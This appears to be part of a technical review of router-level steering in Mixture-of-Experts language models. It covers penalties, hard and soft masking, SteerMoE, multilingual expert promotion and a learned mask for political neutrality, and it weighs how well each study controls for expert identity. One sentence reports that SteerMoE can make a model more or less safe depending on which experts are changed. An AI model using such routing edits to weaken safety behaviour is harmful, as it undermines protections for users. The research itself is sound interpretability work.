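A finite penalty subtracts a fixed number $c$ from an expert's logit and leaves the rest to the router. In the example, expert 1 stays in the selection as long as its logit is above expert 3's, which is 0.5. Its weight is therefore

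$$g_1(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c-1}} \ \text{ for } c < 1.5, \qquad g_1(c) = 0 \ \text{ for } c > 1.5$$

As the penalty rises to 1.5, the penalized expert's weight falls smoothly from 0.73 to about 0.38, and the layer's output falls from 1.92 to 0.51. Expert 3 then replaces it at the same weight, and the layer's output drops abruptly to 0.13. This drop equals the weight of 0.38 times the difference between the penalized expert's output of 3 and expert 3's output of 2. Larger penalties have no further effect.

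The threshold of 1.5 is expert 1's routing margin on this token, meaning its lead over expert 3. The margin differs from token to token, so the same penalty can act as a hard mask on one prompt and a mild adjustment on another. A penalty of 2, for example, removes an expert on every token where its margin is below 2 and only reduces its weight where the margin is larger.

An expert always has the lowest weight in the selection when it drops out. In a model that runs eight experts per token, this weight is usually small, so the jump to zero tends to be small compared with the gradual loss of weight before it. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, measured how much such changes in selection affect the loss. They compressed OLMoE's parameters to four bits each, which changed an average of 0.53 of the eight experts selected for each token. Nearly all the changes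 were swaps between the eighth-ranked and ninth-ranked experts. They then forced the uncompressed model to use the changed selections, which raised its loss by only 2.7% as much as compression had.

Replacing the eighth-ranked expert with the ninth is therefore nearly harmless in OLMoE. The experiment does not show whether hard-masking a top-ranked expert is similarly harmless, because compression almost never changed the top ranks.

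### The SteerMoE rule

SteerMoE, the method of Fayyaz and colleagues, places an expert at the top or bottom of the ranking. It starts from a list of experts to activate and a list to deactivate, which it draws up by comparing how often experts run on contrasting prompts. For each token, it first converts the logits to log-softmax scores:

$$s_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

It then overwrites the scores of the listed experts:

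$$s_e \leftarrow \max_j s_j + \varepsilon \ \text{ (activate)}, \qquad s_e \leftarrow \min_j s_j - \varepsilon \ \text{ (deactivate)}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number such as 0.01, and the maximum and minimum are those of the original scores. The router then applies softmax, top-k selection and renormalisation as usual.

In the example, the log-softmax scores are −0.50, −1.50, −2.00 and −3.50. Deactivating expert 1 lowers its score to −3.51, below all the others, and the output is 0.13, the same as with a hard mask. Activating expert 3 raises its score to −0.49, just above expert 1's. The two then share the weight almost equally, expert 2 is no longer selected, and the output is 2.50.

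Fayyaz and colleagues use log-softmax because the range of logits varies across models and layers, and they want $\varepsilon$ to have a consistent effect. With a softmax router, however, applying the rule to the raw logits would give the same weights. Log-softmax subtracts the same number from every logit, and both the ranking and the final softmax depend only on the differences between logits.

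They describe the steering as soft, because an activated expert gets only about 1% more weight than the router's top-ranked expert and the other experts still contribute. This is true of activation, but deactivation is as strict as a hard mask whenever at least $k$ other experts are available. Activation can also be a large change, because even an expert that the router ranked last for a token gets the largest weight on that token. If the list includes several experts in one layer, they all receive the same score. With $k$ or more of them, the router's original scores no longer affect which experts are selected.

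### How much weight a promoted expert receives

Unlike the SteerMoE rule, adding a large constant to an expert's logit gives that expert nearly all the weight. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) added 8 to the logit of one expert in each of 16 middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The promoted experts had weights of about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 for an expert that the router normally ranks first. The other seven active experts in each of these layers therefore contributed almost nothing.

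When promoting an expert also silences the rest, it is hard to tell which change causes the effect. In one experiment, researchers promoted the experts that normally process the colon in clock times while the model was reading a colon in Python code. Adding 6 to these experts' router scores was enough to rank them first in every steered layer. Increasing the constant from 6 to 8 still raised the probability of a clock-time token from 0.139 to 0.457. The same promoted experts were selected at both values, so the increase must have come from their greater weight.

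Athmaram and colleagues addressed the problem by forcing experts into the selection at chosen weights. At a nominal weight of 0.42, the experts associated with religious words raised the probability of such words to 3.45 times its normal level. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. Randomly chosen experts did not raise the probability above normal at any weight. These results indicate that the choice of expert determines the direction of the effect and the weight determines its size. The actual weights were higher (0.55 and 0.27) because the model renormalised the nominal ones, and this adjustment could differ between the religious-word experts and the random ones.

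Some routers would allow a cleaner test. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) says that Moonlight-16B-A3B ranks its experts by a score plus a learned bias but computes their weights from the score alone. Changing the bias would therefore change which experts run without directly raising the promoted expert's weight.

Promoting an expert also does not show that the model normally depends on it. When Athmaram and colleagues removed a religion expert at one layer, on prompts where the router had selected it, the probability of religious words fell by only 0.09 percentage points more than when they removed a matched expert. The 95% interval ran from a fall of 0.43 points to a rise of 0.24. They suggest that the model may compensate for one missing expert. The two results do not conflict, because the promotion acted on 16 layers and the removal on one.

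### What happens to the remaining weights

A hard mask can also change the overall strength of an MoE layer's output if the selected experts' weights do not have to add up to one, as in OLMoE.

With the logits from the example, the OLMoE rule gives experts 1 and 2 weights of 0.61 and 0.22. Setting expert 1's logit to a very large negative number removes it from the softmax, and experts 2 and 3 get weights of 0.57 and 0.35. If the program computes the softmax first and excludes expert 1 afterward, experts 2 and 3 keep their original probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14. The same two experts run in both cases, but their combined weight is more than two and a half times as large in the first. In general, masking before the softmax multiplies the surviving weights by $1/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the total probability of the masked experts.

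Ali and colleagues tested how much this matters when the same experts are missing. They removed half of the experts in every layer of OLMoE. Average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 51.5% when the surviving experts kept their original probabilities, and to 48.1% when those probabilities were rescaled as if the removed experts had never existed. Replacing each removed expert's output with its average gave 49.1%. Sending tokens to other experts therefore worked better than using a constant only when the probabilities were not rescaled.

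The result reversed in Moonlight and Granite-3.0-3B, which were trained with weights renormalised over the selected experts. With half of the experts removed, renormalising was better by 1.7 and 2.1 points. Ali and colleagues conclude that the best scale is the one used in training. Suppressing a few experts should cause much less distortion than removing half of them, unless those few have high probabilities.

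The same problem affects promotion. Adding 8 to an expert's logit raised OLMoE's total routing weight from about 0.4 to 0.98. Athmaram and colleagues found that promoting the clock-time experts this way did not change the share of digits in the model's output. After they rescaled the weights to their original total, the share rose from 4% to 28%, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. An intervention on an OLMoE expert may therefore fail because the total weight changed, in which case the failure is little evidence about the expert itself.

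### How the change reaches later routers

Every operation in the table also affects routing in later layers. If a later layer's input changes by $\Delta x$, its router logits change by $W_r \Delta x$. If this reverses the order of two experts at the selection boundary, a different expert runs in that layer, and its output changes the input to the layers that follow.

Sakthivel and colleagues' compression experiment suggests that such indirect changes are common. When they left OLMoE's routers uncompressed and compressed everything else, the difference in expert selection fell by only about a fifth. The rest came from changes in the vectors that reached the routers.

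Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, tested how much the effect of replacing an expert depends on later layers switching experts in response. On the last token of multiple-choice questions, they replaced one active expert with an inactive one in up to three layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, and measured the change in the gap between the scores of two candidate answers. When they prevented later layers from switching experts, the average size of this change was still 91% of its original value in Qwen and 93% in Gemma.

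Later switches thus added little to the average size of the effect but made individual effects much harder to predict. Derivatives describe smooth changes and can miss the jump when one expert replaces another. In Qwen, an estimate based on first and second derivatives had an average error of 0.055 with normal routing and 0.0002 with later selections fixed. The measured effects of single replacements also did not simply add up. Summing them identified only 69% of the five most influential combinations in Qwen and 77% in Gemma, so a researcher who suppresses several experts at once needs to measure the combination directly.

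Changes to an expert's neurons or output leave routing in the same layer unchanged, because the router reads its input before the experts run. In *TENP*, He, Zhu and Xiong (2026) compared removing whole experts from DeepSeek-V2-Lite with removing neurons inside experts. Removing whole experts changed how often the router selected the remaining ones, especially in deep layers, and the router stopped selecting some that it had previously used. Removing neurons left the selection frequencies almost unchanged.

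Part of that difference arises because a removed expert cannot be selected, so its tokens have to go elsewhere. Selection frequencies can also hide changes that cancel out across tokens. He and colleagues still found that errors accumulated more slowly across layers after neuron removal. Removing neurons uniformly from all experts caused larger errors in the early layers, but by the middle of the network, removing whole experts had produced the larger error. This is a reason to remove neurons rather than whole experts when a developer wants to leave routing undisturbed.

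### Shared experts

Masking applies only to the routed experts, as *MaskCoFT* (2026) notes for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. If a behaviour depends on a shared expert, a developer has to edit that expert's output or neurons.

Ali and colleagues hypothesize that shared experts might also reduce the effect of changes to routed ones. When the team replaced removed experts with the most similar remaining ones, accuracy was lower than when the router chose the substitutes. The difference was 6.1 points in OLMoE and 3.5 points in Granite, which have no shared experts, but 3.0 points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 1.2 points in Moonlight, which have two each.

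Athmaram and colleagues similarly suggest that shared experts may help explain why promoting religion experts failed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the probability of religious words reached only 0.2 times its level with random experts. But a shared expert is not enough to explain the failure, because Qwen1.5-MoE also has one and its ratio was 3.2.

### Masking at different depths

In *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking*, Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava (2026) tested how tolerance of gating suppression varies across a model's layers. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 40 MoE layers, each with 256 routed experts, eight of which run per token. In each layer, they ranked the experts by the overall magnitude of their parameters and masked the lowest-ranked ones. The task was to translate code between programming languages. They counted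 an output as preserved if it was identical or closely similar to the unmasked model's output.

For hard masking, they set the logits of the chosen experts to a large negative value before top-k selection. They also counted how often the router selected a masked expert and required that count to be zero before assessing the output, which catches programming errors that would leave the experts running. For soft masking, they subtracted 2 or 5 from the logits, so the router could still select a masked expert if its margin was large enough.

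The table shows the results of hard masking on 100 prompts.

| Layers masked | Share masked in each layer | Experts masked | Outputs preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–9) | 40% | 1,020 | 64 |
| Middle (10–29) | 40% | 2,040 | 67 |
| Late (30–39) | 40% | 1,020 | 80 |
| All | 30% | 3,040 | 63 |
| All | 40% | 4,080 | 55 |

The fairest comparison is between the early and late regions, since each covers ten layers and the same number of experts. The late region was clearly less sensitive. The middle region has twice as many layers as the early region but scored similarly, which suggests that each of its layers is less sensitive than each early layer.

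On a separate set of 500 prompts, masking half of the experts in the last five layers, or 640 of the model's 10,240 routed experts, preserved 419 outputs. This was the best of the three policies tested there. Sharma and colleagues suggest that late layers tolerate masking because their routing is more diffuse, which may mean their experts are more interchangeable.

Masking 30% of the experts in every layer passed the selection check but preserved only 150 of 300 outputs. In many failures, the model solved a slightly different problem or mixed its reasoning into the code. The check confirms that the mask worked as intended, but a separate test is needed to show whether the model still behaves normally.

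The evidence on soft masking is weak. Hard-masking the smallest 45% of experts in the late layers preserved 245 of 300 outputs. Hard-masking 30% and applying a soft penalty to the next 15% preserved 252. The difference is seven outputs, and each setting was run only once.

The study covers one model and one task. It has no matched random control, so it does not show whether the late layers would tolerate losing any experts or only those with the smallest parameters.

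*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in OLMoE. The experiment set the outputs of the highest-weighted active experts to zero for individual tokens, one layer at a time, in six layers. Removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by at most 0.083 in the tested layers from 0 to 9, but by 0.431 in the final layer. The median increase in the final layer was below 0.02, so a minority of tokens accounted for most of the average increase.

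The two experiments used different interventions as well as different models. Sharma and colleagues masked experts with small parameters in many layers at once, for every token, and let the router choose substitutes. Engmann and colleagues removed the most heavily weighted experts from one layer, for one token, without replacing them. If a late layer's experts can replace one another but the layer's total output is essential, the model could tolerate the first intervention and fail under the second. Applying both interventions to the same experts in the same model would test this explanation.

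## What steering by expert selection has achieved

Several research teams have changed a model's answers by choosing which of its experts run. They find experts that the router uses more for one kind of text or behaviour than for another, then raise or lower those experts' router scores during inference. The effects range from gains of one or two percentage points on mathematics questions in languages other than English to a fourfold rise in how often a model declines to give a political opinion.

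Only some of the teams checked whether the same change to other experts would have had the same effect.

### Choosing experts with paired prompts

SteerMoE uses pairs of prompts to choose experts, then moves each chosen expert's score just above or just below all the others in its layer. Fayyaz and colleagues used it to make models more faithful to documents. A faithful model answers from the document in its prompt, even where the document contradicts what the model learned in training.

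They built the pairs from SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. One prompt in each pair contained the passage followed by the question, and the other contained only the question. They recorded which experts ran on the tokens of the question, which both prompts share. For each expert $i$ in layer $\ell$, they then calculated the risk difference,

$$\Delta_{\ell,i} = \frac{A^{(1)}_{\ell,i}}{N^{(1)}} - \frac{A^{(2)}_{\ell,i}}{N^{(2)}}$$

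where $A$ is the number of tokens on which the expert ran, $N$ is the number of tokens counted, and the superscripts 1 and 2 stand for the prompts with and without the passage. An expert with a positive score runs more often when the model has the passage. To increase faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues activate experts with the most positive scores and deactivate experts with the most negative ones. The two prompts differ in whether a passage is present, not in whether the model obeys it, so the chosen experts may reflect the content of the prompt more than the behaviour.

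The risk difference tends to be larger for experts that run often. An expert that runs on 30% of tokens with the passage and 20% without it scores 0.1. An expert that runs on 0.5% of tokens with the passage and 0.01% without it scores only about 0.005, although the passage makes it run 50 times as often. A log-odds ratio would rank the rarer expert higher, but it is unstable when the counts are small.

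In a preliminary test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, deactivating the 500 experts with the highest risk difference raised accuracy on the MQuAKE benchmark from 81% to 97%. Deactivating the top 500 by log-odds ratio raised it only to 82%, and deactivating the top 1,000 by the same ratio lowered it to 78%.

Most of the steering is done by deactivating experts. To steer for faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues deactivated 500 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and activated none, and in gpt-oss-120b they deactivated 100 and activated five. Qwen3's text became less fluent with far fewer experts activated than deactivated. The researchers attribute this to steering every token, which forces an activated expert to run even on tokens where it is of no use, whereas deactivation leaves the router free to choose among the remaining experts.

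### Effects on faithfulness to documents

Three of the five faithfulness tests come from the FaithEval suite. In its Inconsistent test, several documents give conflicting answers, and the model should acknowledge the conflict. In Unanswerable, the document lacks the sentence with the answer, and the model should reply that it cannot answer. In Counterfactual, the document contains altered facts that the model should follow. The other two tests, CF-TriviaQA and MQuAKE, also use altered facts. MCTest, a control test made up of ordinary reading questions, checks whether steering damages general ability.

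The table shows accuracy in percent before and after steering. It includes Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model with 16 experts per layer, two of which run on each token.

| Model | Experts changed | Inconsistent | Unanswerable | Counterfactual | CF-TriviaQA | MQuAKE | MCTest (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8% | 28 → 45 | 47 → 59 | 52 → 57 | 81 → 85 | 81 → 97 | 95 → 95 |
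| gpt-oss-120b | 2% | 74 → 88 | 37 → 43 | 35 → 42 | 52 → 64 | 83 → 97 | 95 → 98 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 5% | 40 → 45 | 26 → 38 | 68 → 70 | 82 → 82 | 97 → 94 | 84 → 83 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 78 → 80 | 28 → 24 | 42 → 51 | 64 → 72 | 75 → 91 | 96 → 92 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 17% | 21 → 19 | 29 → 39 | 56 → 64 | 78 → 82 | 39 → 60 | 98 → 95 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 43% | 52 → 55 | 49 → 28 | 64 → 68 | 71 → 79 | 47 → 74 | 95 → 88 |

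Accuracy rose in 25 of the 30 faithfulness results, fell in four and stayed the same in one, for an average gain of about seven points. Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-120b improved on every faithfulness test without losing accuracy on MCTest. OLMoE gained much less, and it lost three points on MQuAKE, where it already scored 97%.

Mixtral had both the largest gain, 27 points on MQuAKE, and the largest loss, 21 points on Unanswerable. The loss may have occurred because the team chose experts using SQuAD passages that always contained the answer. Steering may therefore not have prepared Mixtral for documents that lack one, and a model that relies more on its document may extract a wrong answer from it. This effect is not general, because four of the six models improved on Unanswerable.

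Mixtral also lost the most on MCTest. Fayyaz and colleagues changed 110 of its 256 experts, a far larger share than in any other model. Phi-3.5-MoE, which had the next largest share of its experts changed, lost three points. This is a loose pattern across only six models, but it fits the concern that a whole expert is a coarse unit of intervention when a model has few experts.

The user has to choose how many experts to change for each model and task. Fayyaz and colleagues recommend a grid search that weighs task performance against fluency. If the search uses the same questions as the final test, the measured gain will be somewhat too high.

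SteerMoE can make a model more or less safe, depending on which experts the user promotes or suppresses. As a control, three random selections of 100 experts in gpt-oss-120b had no effect on safety. The paper does not report a random-expert control for faithfulness.

### Steering other languages towards the experts that English uses

Two teams used expert selection to improve answers in languages other than English. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, began by comparing how routers handle the same sentences in different languages. They averaged the routing probabilities over each sentence and measured how far the result diverged from that of the English version. The divergence was high in the first and last layers and much lower in the middle layers. In the middle layers, languages that a model understood well diverged less from English.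 The correlation between divergence and reading comprehension in these layers was −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b.

This suggested that a model might do better in a weaker language if its middle layers used the same experts as in English. To find those experts, Bandarkar and colleagues calculated how much more often each expert ran on English mathematics or medical texts than on general texts, and selected those whose difference exceeded a threshold, such as 0.3. They used the same measure to find experts that run more often in other languages. At thresholds of 0.3 or more, no expert in any of the four models they analysed belonged to both groups.

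They then promoted the mathematics or medicine experts in the middle layers while the model answered questions in other languages. Depending on the model and the task, they either raised each of these experts' logits by half a standard deviation of the layer's router logits or forced the experts to the top of the ranking, as SteerMoE does. The mathematics test was MGSM, which has 250 school problems in each language, and the medical test was a multiple-choice exam. The table gives average accuracy over ten languages for mathematics and 13 for medicine, excluding English.

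| Model | Layers steered | Experts promoted (mathematics, medicine) | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8–35 of 48 | 22, 23 | 76.4 → 78.0 | 68.2 → 69.1 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 8–17 of 32 | 12, 2 | 57.5 → 58.9 | 57.8 → 58.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4–19 of 24 | 9, 6 | 68.9 → 71.5 | 63.8 → 64.5 |

The gains are small but consistent. In mathematics, accuracy rose in 22 of the 30 combinations of model and language and fell in five. The largest gain was in Swahili, where gpt-oss-20b rose from 52.4% to 62.0%. In English, mathematics accuracy fell slightly in all three models. This fits the idea that steering helps a model use, in other languages, abilities it already uses in English, without adding mathematical ability.

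The choice of layers mattered more than the strength of the promotion or the exact threshold. Moving the steered range slightly beyond the middle layers turned the gains into clear losses. Deactivating experts never improved accuracy, in contrast to SteerMoE's results on faithfulness. Bandarkar and colleagues state that random interventions on the router generally reduce accuracy, but their main text gives no figures for this. It also does not compare the gains with those from promoting the same number of random experts in the same middle layers.

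The threshold and the type of promotion were adjusted for each model and task. If the test questions were used to choose these settings, that alone could produce a gain of about a point.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, used a related method on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They promoted experts in the middle layers according to how strongly the router associates each one with English or Chinese, the two languages that dominate the model's training data. They left out experts that belong almost exclusively to one language. For an expert with router logit $z_{\ell,i}$ the rule was

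$$z_{\ell,i} \leftarrow z_{\ell,i} + \lambda\, W_{\ell,i}\, |z_{\ell,i}|$$

where $W_{\ell,i}$ is the share of the expert's total use that comes from the source language and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The expert thus receives a larger boost if the source language uses it heavily and if its logit for the current token is already large.

With English as the source, average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems in six other languages rose from 80.8% to 82.7%, and with Chinese as the source it rose to 81.5%. Swahili gained 7.2 points with English as the source, nearly two thirds of the total improvement, while the other five languages gained an average of 0.8 points.

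Chen and colleagues conclude that steering works best between related languages, because the Chinese source raised the Japanese score by 0.8 points and the English source did not raise it. The evidence for this is thin. Every score is a multiple of 0.8, which fits a test of 125 questions per language, so the Japanese gain would be a single question. German is closely related to English, yet its score also rose by 0.8 points with the Chinese source and did not rise with the English one.

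Both teams found that promotion helps only in the middle layers. Accuracy fell when Chen and colleagues applied their rule in early or late layers.

### Switching off the experts of one language

Masking experts had much larger effects than promoting them. Chen and colleagues looked for language-exclusive experts, meaning experts that get most of their use from a single language. They started with the experts that the router chose most often for each language in each layer, and calculated each expert's share of use by language:

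$$W^{(a)}_{\ell,i} = \frac{p^{(a)}_{\ell,i}}{\sum_{b} p^{(b)}_{\ell,i}}$$

Here $p^{(a)}_{\ell,i}$ is the fraction of tokens in language $a$ on which the expert runs, and the sum covers all languages analyzed. An expert is exclusive to a language if this share exceeds a threshold. The team applied a hard mask to each language's exclusive experts in the early, middle or late layers.

The team tested eight languages on MGSM and measured accuracy and language consistency. Language consistency is a score for whether the answer stays in the intended language. The table shows averages over the eight languages.

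| Layers masked | Accuracy in the masked language | Accuracy in the other languages | Consistency in the masked language | Consistency in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 84.5 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| Early | 73.1 | 83.3 | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Middle | 83.6 | 84.2 | 90.6 | 90.9 |
| Late | 78.4 | 84.2 | 56.9 | 90.8 |

Masking experts in the early layers mainly damaged comprehension, and the model repeatedly misread the conditions of a problem. Accuracy in Swahili dropped from 54.8% to 6.8%, while the same mask lowered average accuracy in the other seven languages by only 1.6 points. Masking Bengali's own early experts reduced its accuracy from 84.8% to 53.6%. In German, Spanish, French, Japanese and English, accuracy changed by about three points or less.

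With late masking, the model could still solve problems in French and German but no longer kept to the right language. In French, accuracy rose from 86.4% to 88.0% while language consistency fell from 88.0 to 3.6. In German, accuracy rose slightly while consistency fell from 86.0 to 12.4. In a translation test, late masking reduced average consistency from 97.2 to 60.9, and the failure appeared even when the model only had to repeat a text in its original language. English was unaffected in both tests.

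Intervening on late language-exclusive experts is therefore an effective way to control the language of the output. This is one of the better-supported results because the team compared languages and found that the damage was almost entirely confined to the one whose experts they masked.

The lack of an effect in the middle layers is harder to interpret because the mask removes fewer experts there. Chen and colleagues found far fewer language-exclusive experts in these layers than in early or late ones. They take the result as causal evidence that the middle layers work independently of language. Masking equal numbers of experts at each depth would show whether the middle layers are really less sensitive.

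### A learned mask for political neutrality

SteerMoE and the multilingual methods score each expert separately. *MASCing* (te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small network to predict a model's behaviour from all its routing scores together, and used that network to decide which experts to promote or suppress. One of its tasks was political neutrality, meaning that models should decline to give a personal opinion on political questions but still offer neutral information.

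The team took 1,500 questions from international opinion surveys and asked each in five ways, for example "Which option do you personally choose, and why?" Two language models judged whether each answer took a position, and the team kept an answer for training only if both judges agreed. It then trained the small network, which it calls a surrogate, to predict from the router logits whether the model would take a position.

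The surrogate is an LSTM, a network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. For every token in the prompt, it receives the router logits of all the layers, compressed to 16 numbers per layer. After the last token, it outputs a probability that the model will take no position. The surrogate also uses the logits of experts that the router did not select, so it can detect an expert that repeatedly and narrowly misses selection.

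Because the surrogate is differentiable, te Lintelo and colleagues could use gradient descent to find changes to the logits that would alter its prediction. They gave each expert one adjustable number $S_{\ell,i}$ and minimised

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{Z \in \mathcal{D}} -\log f\big(Z + \sigma S\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,i} |S_{\ell,i}|$$

where $Z$ is the full set of router logits for one prompt, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $f$ is the surrogate's probability of the desired behaviour and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logits in each layer. The second term penalises changes to many experts. After training, the team set all entries of magnitude 0.1 or less to zero. What remains is a mask that raises some experts' logits and lowers others':

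$$z_{\ell,i} \leftarrow z_{\ell,i} + \alpha\,\sigma_\ell\, S_{\ell,i}$$

The factor $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The team applied the mask only while the model processed the prompt, and the model generated its answer with normal routing. Any effect on the answer therefore came from changes in how the model processed the prompt.

The team tested the method on four models that often took positions. With the mask, the models took no position on an average of 75.4% of questions, up from 31.8%. They also declined to answer 2.5 percentage points more of the harmless, non-political questions, and their accuracy on three general benchmarks fell by 3.8 points. The team chose $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ on a separate set of questions, so the choice of settings did not inflate the results.

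Two control experiments tested whether it matters which experts the mask changes. One moved the mask's non-zero entries to randomly chosen experts anywhere in the model. The other moved each entry to a randomly chosen expert in the same layer. Both kept the number and values of the entries and the strength $\alpha$ unchanged, and the team repeated each experiment three times.

| Model | No mask | Learned mask | Entries moved within each layer | Entries moved across all layers |
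|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 34.3 | 78.1 | 58.9 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 20.2 | 84.3 | 27.6 | 19.4 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 26.4 | 75.7 | – | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 46.4 | 63.6 | – | – |

Moving the entries across the whole model removed the effect entirely, so disturbing the routers by a similar amount is not enough to make a model neutral. Moving them within each layer preserved 56% of the gain in Phi-3.5-MoE but only 12% in Qwen3. The choice of experts within each layer therefore accounts for most of the effect in Qwen3, while in Phi-3.5-MoE intervening at the right depth seems to achieve more than half of it.

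The figure for Phi-3.5-MoE may overstate the role of depth. The model has only 16 experts per layer, so if a mask changes several experts in a layer, a random rearrangement will often place an entry on an expert that the original mask also changed. This is less likely in Qwen3, which has 128 experts per layer.

The team also replaced the LSTM surrogate with simpler ones. The simplest, a linear classifier that used averages over all tokens, still predicted the behaviour with an accuracy of 78.5% in Phi-3.5-MoE and 80.0% in Qwen3, compared with 87.2% and 85.0% for the LSTM. But the masks it produced were almost useless, with neutrality at 33.8% and 22.6%. Experts whose scores help to predict a behaviour therefore do not necessarily control it.

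te Lintelo and colleagues attribute the LSTM's advantage to the order of the tokens. When they trained it on shuffled tokens, neutrality reached only 41.2% and 34.7%. However, a non-linear classifier that also ignored order did better than the shuffled LSTM, with 50.0% and 38.4%. Some of the loss from shuffling may therefore come from training an LSTM on a meaningless sequence.

The mask works only within a narrow range of strengths. In Qwen3, a strength $\alpha$ of up to 0.75 had almost no effect. At 1.25, the model took no position on 90.8% of the questions used to choose the settings. At 1.5, the share of harmless questions it declined was also 50 percentage points higher than without the mask, and at 2, more than a fifth of its answers were incoherent. This pattern is consistent with top-k selection, where small shifts seldom change which experts are selected.

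A mask can also be too broad. Without the penalty on the number of changes, the Qwen3 mask kept 5,083 of 6,144 entries and did not increase neutrality. The team suggests that many small changes can make the surrogate's prediction wrong without reaching the experts that produce the behaviour in the full model.

### Steering with one or two experts

Mengru Wang and colleagues' 2025 paper *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking* presents RICE, a method that changes far fewer experts than SteerMoE. According to Fayyaz and colleagues, RICE amplifies two "cognitive experts" in models that reason in writing before they answer, which improved the models' performance in mathematics and science.

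RICE selects the two experts by their association with the special token that marks the model's reasoning. The measure is normalised pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{nPMI}(e,t) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(e,t)}{p(e)\,p(t)}}{-\ln p(e,t)}$$

where $p(e,t)$ is the probability that expert $e$ runs and token $t$ is present, and $p(e)$ and $p(t)$ are the separate probabilities. The value is 1 if the two always occur together and 0 if they are independent.

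Bandarkar and colleagues note that RICE multiplies the experts' weights by a factor, whereas their method adds to the logits. Fayyaz and colleagues list three limitations of RICE: it needs a model with an explicit reasoning token, cannot deactivate experts, and targets only reasoning effort. Attributing the gain to the chosen experts would require a comparison with other experts that run equally often, as it would for the mathematics experts that Do and colleagues promoted.

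In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ivan Ternovtsii and Yurii Bilak steered with a single expert at a time. They trained their own small language models, with 76 to 84 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. Each of the eight layers has 1,024 experts, and each expert has only one neuron, which reads one direction of the residual stream and writes along another. The results are therefore not evidence about experts that contain hundreds or thousands of neurons.

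The models also use an unusual router. It maps each token to a point in a 64-dimensional space, where every expert has a learned location called a centroid, and selects the experts whose centroids have the highest cosine similarity to the token's point. To steer towards expert $e$, Ternovtsii and Bilak move the point $q$ towards that expert's centroid $c_e$:

$$q \leftarrow \frac{q + \lambda c_e}{\lVert q + \lambda c_e \rVert}$$

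They identified what each expert does from the words that its output direction makes more likely. For example, one expert promotes "before", "after" and "prior", and another promotes the names of European capitals. By their count, the top ten words all belonged to one coherent category for about 15% of the experts.

The table compares steering towards an expert with blocking it, on prompts that suit the category. The figures are relative changes in the probability of words in that category.

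| Category | Steering towards an expert | Blocking one expert of the category | Blocking one random expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | +191% | −33.7% | 0.0% |
| Places | +41% | −23.2% | 0.0% |
| Cardinal numbers | +63% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Discourse connectives | +7% | −0.4% | 0.0% |

Steering raised the probability of time words from 0.17 to 0.49. The effect also held on prompts unrelated to time, such as "The recipe calls for". The probability of time words rose on 98% of 44 varied prompts, with a median increase of 321%. For place words, it rose on 90% of 39 prompts, with a median increase of 56%. Steering had much less effect on other categories, raising the probability of legal words by 19%, scientific words by 18% and social words by 3%.

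Blocking the experts for numbers and connectives had almost no effect because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Steering towards the same kind of expert still raised the probability of number words by 63%. An expert can therefore be useful for adding something to the output even when the model barely uses it on that prompt.

Steering towards two experts at once worked well only when they were in different layers. Steering towards a time expert in one layer and a number expert in another kept most of each effect. Time words rose 513%, compared with 567% for the time expert alone. When the time expert was paired with a place expert in the same layer, time words rose only 41%. Ternovtsii and Bilak explain that adding a centroid changes the token's position relative to every expert in the layer, so steering towards one expert also affects the selection of others.

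A version of the model with an ordinary linear router showed comparable steering effects. The cosine router's advantage is that one can inspect the centroids to see what the experts do. With the linear router, the researchers had to find the experts by recording which ones ran.

### Which results had a control for expert identity

The studies differ in how well they show that the choice of experts matters.

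| Result | Comparison | Outcome of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fayyaz and colleagues: faithfulness | Experts ranked by log-odds ratio, in one model on one benchmark | Small gain or a loss |
| Fayyaz and colleagues: safety | Random experts, in one model | No effect |
| Bandarkar and colleagues: promoting task experts | Random interventions, without figures | Lower accuracy |
| Chen and colleagues: promoting shared experts | Other layers only | Lower accuracy |
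| Chen and colleagues: masking exclusive experts | The experts of other languages | Little effect |
| te Lintelo and colleagues: political neutrality | The same mask values on other experts | Part of the effect within layers, none across layers |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak: steering towards an expert | The unsteered model only | – |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak: blocking an expert | Random experts | No effect |

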